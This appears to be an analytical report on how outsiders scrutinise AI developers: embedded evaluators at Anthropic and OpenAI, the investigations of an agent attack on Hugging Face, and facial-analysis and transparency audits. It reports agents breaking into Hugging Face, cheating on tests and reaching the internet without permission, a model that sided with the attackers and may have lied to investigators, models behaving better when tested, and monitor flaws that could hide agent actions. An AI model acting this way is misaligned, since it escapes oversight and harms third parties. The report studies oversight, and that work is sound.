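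Each account also covers details the other omits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues give the gist of those instructions, which told the agents to attack each target only through one specified weakness and said they would fail if they did anything else. They add that the test's creators think 30–40% of the targets can't be beaten that way, and that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures support this, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 (out of 898) that none of its models had ever solved.

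OpenAI itself disclosed the facts most embarrassing to it. It said that training had reinforced some of the cheating, and that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs. The outside investigators could not have reported any of this because it was out of scope, and they did not check OpenAI's claims about it. OpenAI says the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding, though CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser.

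The outsiders' conclusions also call for some caution. They had so much material that they handed much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and taking the attacking agents' side too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agreement between their report and OpenAI's is not strong confirmation, because both relied on data that OpenAI had collected and OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work for its own.

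OpenAI would clearly have investigated anyway, so outsiders mostly contributed an account of the agents' behavior that OpenAI did not write, with its limits stated in detail. That seems worth having, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent. Critics could fairly object that OpenAI gets credit for openness while deciding which questions outsiders may ask, and that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents, as it does for plane crashes. According to The Decoder, METR had said a full investigation, which would look for causes in training and assess the planned fixes, could take weeks or months. Embedded evaluators might have the time and access to do one.

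### Studying harms that companies neglect

Some outsiders study harms that a developer has little commercial reason to publicize. The Gender Shades audit of facial recognition is a famous example. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this work companies leave to others. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight subjects. When people from several institutions wrote a paper together, each institution got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

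Company safety research concentrated on testing models and on alignment, and companies published little on ethics and bias compared with universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that this subject "now only receives attention from academic researchers". That is probably too strong, because their chart leaves out any subject on which an institution had fewer than ten papers. A company with nine papers on bias would appear to have none.

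A separate keyword search looked for papers on high-risk uses and harms, and the gap there was uneven:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behavior | 16 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |

The universities published a bit over twice as many generative AI papers overall, so companies devoted a larger share of their papers to errors than universities did, and a smaller share to misinformation. This fits a commercial explanation, because a customer who gets wrong answers may cancel, while misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't customers. But universities also published little on the high-risk subjects, which together made up 6% of their papers and 4% of the companies'. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

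It is harder to tell who uses this research than who uses a fault report. Strauss and colleagues want it to inform regulators and shared industry practice, but they measured publications rather than effects. A company that does such work also has reasons not to publish it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people would take on. He spoke anonymously and only about OpenAI.

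Counting papers misses safety work by both companies and outsiders. It leaves out whatever companies learn and don't publish, and Strauss and colleagues also excluded system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's risks and test results. Among outsiders, their study didn't cover journalists, nonprofits such as METR, or people who report a fault by email. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, so a study of teenagers who fall in love with a chatbot might be left out. Counts also give trivial and important papers equal weight.

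### What only developers have

The strongest evidence for the developers' side is that much safety research needs information only they have. Companies hold the records of what users ask and how models reply, reports of internal safety failures, and the data they use to adjust a model's behavior. Strauss and colleagues say that outsiders can hardly verify a company's safety claims without this information. They propose giving academics limited samples of the records, giving accredited auditors more under confidentiality agreements, and giving regulators the power to demand the rest.

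Computing power is another obstacle. Transformer reported that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department has. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. But some company employees reported having little more access than academics.

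How much access outsiders need depends on the task. The researchers who found the GPT-3.5 leak needed the model's answers, while someone studying how a harmful habit arose in training needs the training records. Access also affects which companies get examined. Longpre and colleagues found that outsiders mostly tested OpenAI's models, which were popular and easy to reach, and Meta's Llama, which they could download and attack without risking an account. A company that kept its models closed and enforced its rules strictly would probably have faced less scrutiny, even if its models were no safer.

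Other researchers also cite company papers more than university papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI papers, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. After adjusting for subject, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

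This is good evidence that company research is influential, and it counts against any suggestion that outsiders do most of the safety work that matters. It is weaker evidence of quality, because people building on a famous model will cite the paper that describes how its developer trained it. Universities also often work out the basic ideas that companies later apply, and citation counts would barely reflect work such as repairing a data leak.

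### Are the outsiders independent?

Outside work is most valuable if outsiders notice things that insiders don't. Transformer argued that researchers worried about catastrophe have built a closed world of their own, which makes this less likely. Many of them publish on their own forums rather than in journals, partly because peer review is slow. They often share friends, housemates and partners with company staff. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. Many of the nonprofits also rely on the same few donors, above all Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article disclosed.)

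Some fear the result is groupthink. If outside evaluators and company safety teams share assumptions, ten outside reports may amount to far fewer than ten independent checks. Transformer cited a paper comparing recent studies of deceptive AI to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the animals did.

Readers of Transformer replied that much of this was out of date. One said that most graduates of MATS, a large training program for safety researchers, publish at mainstream conferences, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had made a big push to involve traditional academics. Another said the field now includes government institutes, startups and universities, and doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. A third thought that fast progress requires insularity, and that committees and peer review would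 wreck that progress.

Those replies are reader comments without much evidence, but the point about conferences is a reasonable answer to the complaint about peer review. That point doesn't address shared funders or friendships, since a researcher can publish at a top conference and still hesitate to embarrass a former colleague. The argument for speed is weakest where outsiders are supposed to be checking a company, because a developer already has fast researchers who know its systems well but lacks people with no reason to go easy on it.

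## Can evaluators working inside a company still hold it to account?

Embedded evaluators can learn far more than people who test a finished product. At Anthropic, some of them can also publish their conclusions without the company's permission. But Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators and decide what to show them, and the evaluators can't make either company change anything. They can still help hold a developer to account if somebody with more power acts on their reports.

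### Why did outsiders ask to come in?

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies AI models that covertly work against the people who run them, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems. Company staff use a model long before the public does, and during that time a badly behaved model could run without authorization or tamper with its successor's training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so even a perfect check just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

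Many risks also depend on what the company does with the model. An evaluator with access only to the model can't find out whether monitoring software covers every team that uses the model, or whether anyone reads the alerts on weekends.

Some models also recognize tests and behave better during them. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless to evaluators but act differently in real use. Evaluators therefore want to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

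Apollo Research concedes that a developer's own staff know their training runs better than any visitor, but it argues against leaving all this work to them. It says that looking for scheming takes different skills from building models, that these skills don't help a developer sell products, and that one group of specialists could serve several developers. The specialists could also examine trade secrets and publish only their conclusion. Developers can share the specialists' expertise only if several of them let the specialists in.

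METR had worked with non-public material before its staff worked inside either company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) also reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published both its original and updated reviews and described the differences between them.

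### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

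METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists the permitted redactions, which cover much the same material that METR can't see. METR may tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. This right matters a lot because readers will judge a gap in a chapter on training methods differently if METR has said that the public ought to see what was there.

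Most evaluators will get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
3. Those in the third have access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second. METR is so far the only one.

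SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio promises to keep control of the analysis and wording in its public reports. Anthropic's approval rule doesn't break that promise but makes it less useful, because Anthropic decides whether anyone outside can read the report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review.

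These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR made public its own proposal, which asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

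### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert the company's controls, that tough testing doesn't provoke them to, that they haven't tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.
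- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two have agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is gaming a score instead of doing the task.
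- Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside a model as it works, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can speak only to OpenAI employees whom the company has selected, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way.

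Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo could look for the gap in the records, but only if the records cover the models and dates that the two sides agreed on. Otherwise it would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publicly disclose the refusal and how it limits the findings, but not the story about the monitor. An engineer who wasn't on OpenAI's list could hardly have told Apollo without OpenAI finding out, which would probably deter the people with the most to tell.

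The terms for three of the placements are public in some detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to the four claims | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
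| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Staff | Six | Six | People whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports with independent conclusions | Own report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
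| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |

### How do the terms compare with what evaluators asked for?

On 18 September, six days after Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in an essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations published a letter on how to embed them, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, who fears catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is known for her work on bias in facial recognition. Their two camps of critics rarely cite each other, so this much agreement is unusual. Neither company clearly meets all five of the letter's conditions.

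1. Independence. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce does well here. SecureBio doesn't have full control while Anthropic must approve publication. Goodfire is the most doubtful case. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion. (Goodfire reportedly said no.)

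2. Several evaluators with different expertise. OpenAI has signed up four at once, though all of them work on alignment and safeguards. Anthropic's evaluators cover a wider range of risks, including biological weapons, but only METR has deep access.

3. Openness. The letter would allow redactions for a limited time and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's categories are narrow enough to come close. OpenAI's "other non-public information" could cover almost anything Transluce sees. On the other hand, the letter also asks for direct contact with company boards, and Transluce can take complaints straight to a board committee.

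4. Protection from retaliation, including lawsuits. Transluce has published a fairly full account of its terms, and they contain no such protection. Its refusal of OpenAI's money does at least mean that OpenAI can't punish it by stopping payment.

5. Access equal to that of highly privileged employees. METR nearly has this at Anthropic, although the letter makes an exception for customers' data and not for model architecture. OpenAI's evaluators don't have it. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab says outright that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

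Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter, and eight weeks later his organization accepted less than the minimum. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since Transluce has disclosed the shortfall and expects broader access for a follow-up in early 2027, and refusing would have left OpenAI's tests without this check. But it suggests that OpenAI has the stronger bargaining position.

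### How much assurance could these assessments give?

Good access doesn't guarantee a trustworthy conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve:

- AAL-1 was the best existing practice when the paper came out in January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about one particular system.
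- At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels. METR's placement at Anthropic might support AAL-2 conclusions, since METR can look at the company's practices as a whole and check claims against internal records. Apollo and Transluce will study in depth a few questions that OpenAI has agreed to, so their conclusions will probably be closer to AAL-1. These are rough guesses about assessments that have barely begun.

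The paper also recommends that audit conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change. A six-week visit is poorly suited to keeping conclusions current, because OpenAI may have changed its tests by the time anyone reads Transluce's report, whereas an evaluator who stays can check them again.

### What have embedded evaluators found so far?

The best evidence comes from an earlier pilot at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The two had access to code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and its devices never left the building.

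Two outside evaluators with inside access found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. This is good evidence that outsiders with such access can find serious faults quickly, and that a company will act on them. OpenAI was already expanding the system, so it might have found some of the faults without them.

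OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which METR and Redwood published on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions independently. They said they expected future evaluations to be more open.

The autumn placements will take longer to judge. Transluce starts work in early December, and Apollo's four months will probably run into 2027. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, think OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

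### Are the evaluators too close, too few or too easy to remove?

Evaluators and company staff often have friends and former employers in common, and some now work in the same office. Anthropic wants its employees to treat METR's people like colleagues, which should help METR find things out but may make it harder for them to embarrass anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction, and disclosure of financial ties. OpenAI's rules for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such rules can stop an evaluator from seeking a job at the company next month, but they can't do much about friendship. The July pilot is mildly reassuring, since the evaluators did report serious flaws.

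The teams are also small. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* includes his comments and those of John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the deal the best news he had seen all week. Krell also calls it a real step and would rather have it than not. Even if a small team finds faults, it can't show that there are no others, so an unalarming report from six people should reassure readers only about the parts they examined.

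Evaluators could read more by handing work to AI, though the Hugging Face investigators found that their AI made mistakes. Adding people would be more reliable, but few have the right skills, and each additional person might take secrets to a rival. That worry is easy to understand with METR, which has staff inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI too.

The company also decides who gets access, so it can choose evaluators it expects to be gentle and not invite back those who aren't. An evaluator who hopes for a second visit has a reason to soften the first report, even if nobody asks for that. The main protection at present is the embarrassment of being seen to punish criticism. If Anthropic removed METR just after a harsh report, reporters would notice, and competitors would probably tell customers. This protection is weaker when a fixed term runs out and the company doesn't renew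 it, because pilots are expected to end.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". By that standard OpenAI's November terms fall short. Mowshowitz says so while welcoming the program, and he praises OpenAI's choice of partners. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told Boise State Public Radio that the evaluators have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

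OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. If this is all true, the program would be a good first step, but still less than Altman had promised.

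OpenAI may also be following a different promise. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In November OpenAI said its assessments supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, and he worries that the company is quietly replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one.

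Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's earlier principles, from September, included time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is a reasonable request, and people who report security flaws commonly agree to it. But it needs a deadline, or a slow repair could delay publication indefinitely.

### Are they like bank examiners?

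Anthropic has compared its arrangement to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because inspectors at large banks work in whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The legal difference is even bigger, because American bank examiners can demand a bank's records and the bank can't make them leave. Their agencies can also fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. Anthropic invited METR, which can't order the company to do anything.

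Unlike bank examiners, METR can appeal to the public if a company ignores it. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Legal powers also don't guarantee that anyone will use them in time. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023.

In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgment on it, but the consequences have to come from customers, investors, officials or the company's own board. If none of them cares, METR can publish a critical report without any effect on the company.

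Under OpenAI's arrangement, Transluce will privately give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as supposedly having the power to halt a model's release. If it does, a worried committee could have more effect than extensive press coverage. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the committee had read the report or acted on it.

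### What does an evaluator gain, and what does it give up?

Evaluators working inside a company can learn much more than outsiders can. An outsider with an ordinary account can learn how a released model responds to prompts. METR's staff at Anthropic can ask how a fault arose, who knew about it and whether the repair worked, and they can look for answers in internal records as well as in what managers tell them.

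What an evaluator gives up depends heavily on the contract. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses, and it can't publish any of those results, even though the danger from internally used models was one of the main reasons for letting evaluators in. The public will therefore get findings about released models, which outsiders could already test to some extent, while OpenAI and its board committee get the rest. Fixes based on those private findings could still make people safer, but they would do little to help outsiders judge the company.

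Confidentiality also makes an evaluator's silence harder to interpret. If a tester with no contract doesn't mention a problem, she probably hasn't found one, but an embedded evaluator may have found one that she can't talk about. METR's right to describe and dispute redactions at Anthropic largely solves this for its formal reports. It helps less when a reporter or legislator asks METR what it thinks of Anthropic, because an honest answer might draw on things its staff saw inside the company.

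## Does public exposure change what developers do?

Companies have fixed specific faults after researchers or reporters publicly named them. The best evidence comes from facial analysis software in 2018, well before ChatGPT. It is much less clear that exposure gets companies to fix faults nobody has measured, or to keep a promise that has become expensive to keep.

### The Gender Shades audits

In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photo. They used portraits of parliamentarians from six countries, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies their paper with the company names removed. In February 2018 they published it as *Gender Shades*, with the companies named, and The New York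 Times covered it.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether the publicity had worked. By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Megvii after 189 and 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. (The abstract writes these figures as percentages, but they are one error rate minus another. IBM's 17.7 points took it from nearly 35% to 17%, so it roughly halved its errors.)

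Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between the groups that each product served worst and best:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
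| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

The audit probably caused at least some of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The researchers had not released the photos, so the companies couldn't have trained their software on those exact images, although the paper contained enough detail for them to assemble a similar set. But the products might have been improving anyway, and 66 days is so short that IBM may already have been working on a new version.

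The last two rows can't serve as a control group, because nobody measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon's gap could have been 50 points then, which would mean it improved about as much as IBM without being named, or 31 points, which would mean it didn't improve at all. The researchers also didn't pick the companies at random. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the original three partly for their market share. The follow-up added Amazon because it was promoting facial recognition to police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure even though that audit didn't name it.

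Amazon also released a new version after the follow-up named it, and a later test makes the case a bit stronger. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on photos of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). On gender, the gap was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited. Amazon's 0.5 is not directly comparable with its earlier 31.4 because the photos were different. But this was the second time that the companies named in an earlier audit did far better than a company that wasn't.

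The same test also showed that the improvement was narrow. The researchers asked the software to guess each celebrity's age to within eight years, a task the earlier audits had not covered. Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points between the best- and worst-served groups, while Clarifai's was 11. Raji and colleagues suggest that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks the audits cover. Eighty celebrities is a small sample, and four of the six researchers worked at Google, which competes with Microsoft and Amazon. Still, the result is what one would expect if engineers work on the specific problems that critics raise.

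Addressing the complaint also had drawbacks. To get more varied training data, IBM collected faces from photos on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to this. And some critics didn't want better facial analysis, because software that works equally well on everyone is also more useful for surveillance.

These critics got more of what they wanted in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to police until Congress passed a law. Microsoft later said it would retire gender classification from faces, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League, which Buolamwini founded, attributes the companies' decisions on police use to the aftermath of the killing and growing opposition to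 surveillance. The audits had given campaigners evidence to cite, but sales to police had continued for two years after that evidence appeared, so the protests were probably the more immediate cause.

### Did a public score make companies more open?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large general-purpose models out of 100. A company gets one point for each type of information it discloses, such as how much energy it used for training or whether it will sue people who test its models in good faith. The Index measures openness rather than safety, so a company that disclosed bad practices could still score well.

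| Edition | Companies | Average score | Questions | Who collected the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Original 100 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same 100 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Revised 100 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to a new way of collecting answers. For the first edition, the researchers searched the internet and may have missed some information. For the second, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports, then discussed the scores with them over several weeks. The companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. This added 14.2 points to the average score, which is two-thirds the size of the 21-point rise.

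This is unusually direct evidence that outsiders changed what companies disclosed, since the companies released the information as part of the researchers' exercise. But they may have been responding to the researchers' request rather than to public embarrassment. The six companies the Index scored for the first time in 2024 averaged 57.5, only one point less than the eight it had scored before. If low marks in 2023 had shamed companies into openness, those eight should have been well ahead.

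That comparison has its own problems. Five of the 19 companies approached didn't take part, so the rest were probably more willing than average. The newcomers could also have read the first edition and seen what earned points. Gains also varied widely between companies, with AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

Changes to the index explain much of the drop in the average score from 58 to 41. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), who in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describe the drop as a reversal of earlier progress, had rewritten the questions and added four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), all of which scored in the bottom half. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. In their summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers ask readers to keep the changed criteria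 in mind.

Some companies did become more secretive, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but it withheld them in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, didn't publish a technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained it might have broken a public commitment. These companies disclosed less even though they knew they were being scored publicly in the Index.

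Direct contact with the researchers raised scores again in 2025. After seeing their provisional results, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. Some of these changes disclosed new information, while others only explained more clearly what the companies had already published.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses also seem to care more about transparency, perhaps because their customers may want to know what is in a product before they build on it. The top three scorers are all companies of this kind, and IBM got 95. Some companies told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. In 2025 the Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and all five landed in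 the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. That is a guess about motives, but if it's right, a public score can discourage very poor transparency without encouraging companies to do much better than that.

### Scorecards for promises and safety

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including to test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checks for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

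The study scored companies only once, so it can't show whether any of them changed. OpenAI might have scored 83% even if it had made no commitments. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the first group's existing business was closer to what the White House wanted. A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything.

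Some points were also very easy to get. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, was to mark AI-generated audio and images, and half of the companies met it automatically because they didn't make models that generate either. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also promotes their products, but none met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

The clearest sign of change is in what companies publish about protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing that met the commitment to protect weights. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies described how they protect theirs, and Wan and colleagues say that the Index led some of them to do so. The two counts use different lists of companies and different scoring rules. Two of the researchers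 worked on both projects, so they are crediting their own work, but they corresponded with the companies and were well placed to see who published what after being asked.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. Between December 2024 and July 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from a C to a C+ and OpenAI's from a D+ to a C. Both companies' transparency scores fell over roughly the same period, but the two indexes measure different things, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The higher grades are weak evidence that either company became safer, because the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between those editions, and the grades depend partly on the panel's judgment, which can change even when the company and the questions stay the same.

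AI Lab Watch, the rating project run by Stein-Perlman, shows how much some of this scrutiny depends on one person. A company that expects its critics to move on can wait instead of changing what it does. In April 2025 Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's rewritten safety framework "clearly better" but "totally inadequate". In May he launched a new scorecard, and in June he argued that companies' test reports mostly don't support their claims. In mid-November that was still the blog's newest post, and the list of posts included no announcement that he had stopped and no explanation for the silence.

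### Could the improvement be for show?

Safety-washing would also produce rising scores. A company that knows which questions are in an index can answer the easy ones and skip the ones that take more work. The 2024 transparency results fit this pattern. Of 14 companies, 12 described their models' risks, but only five had evaluated unintentional harm and only four had evaluated deliberate misuse. A company can write a paragraph about risk in an afternoon, while a good evaluation can take months and might produce embarrassing results.

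Companies can also choose a flattering way to measure themselves. After Gender Shades, IBM reported that its new software was wrong about only 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the guesses its software made with at least 99% confidence, while the auditors counted them all. IBM's product had improved by either measure, but its announcement made the problem look nearly solved.

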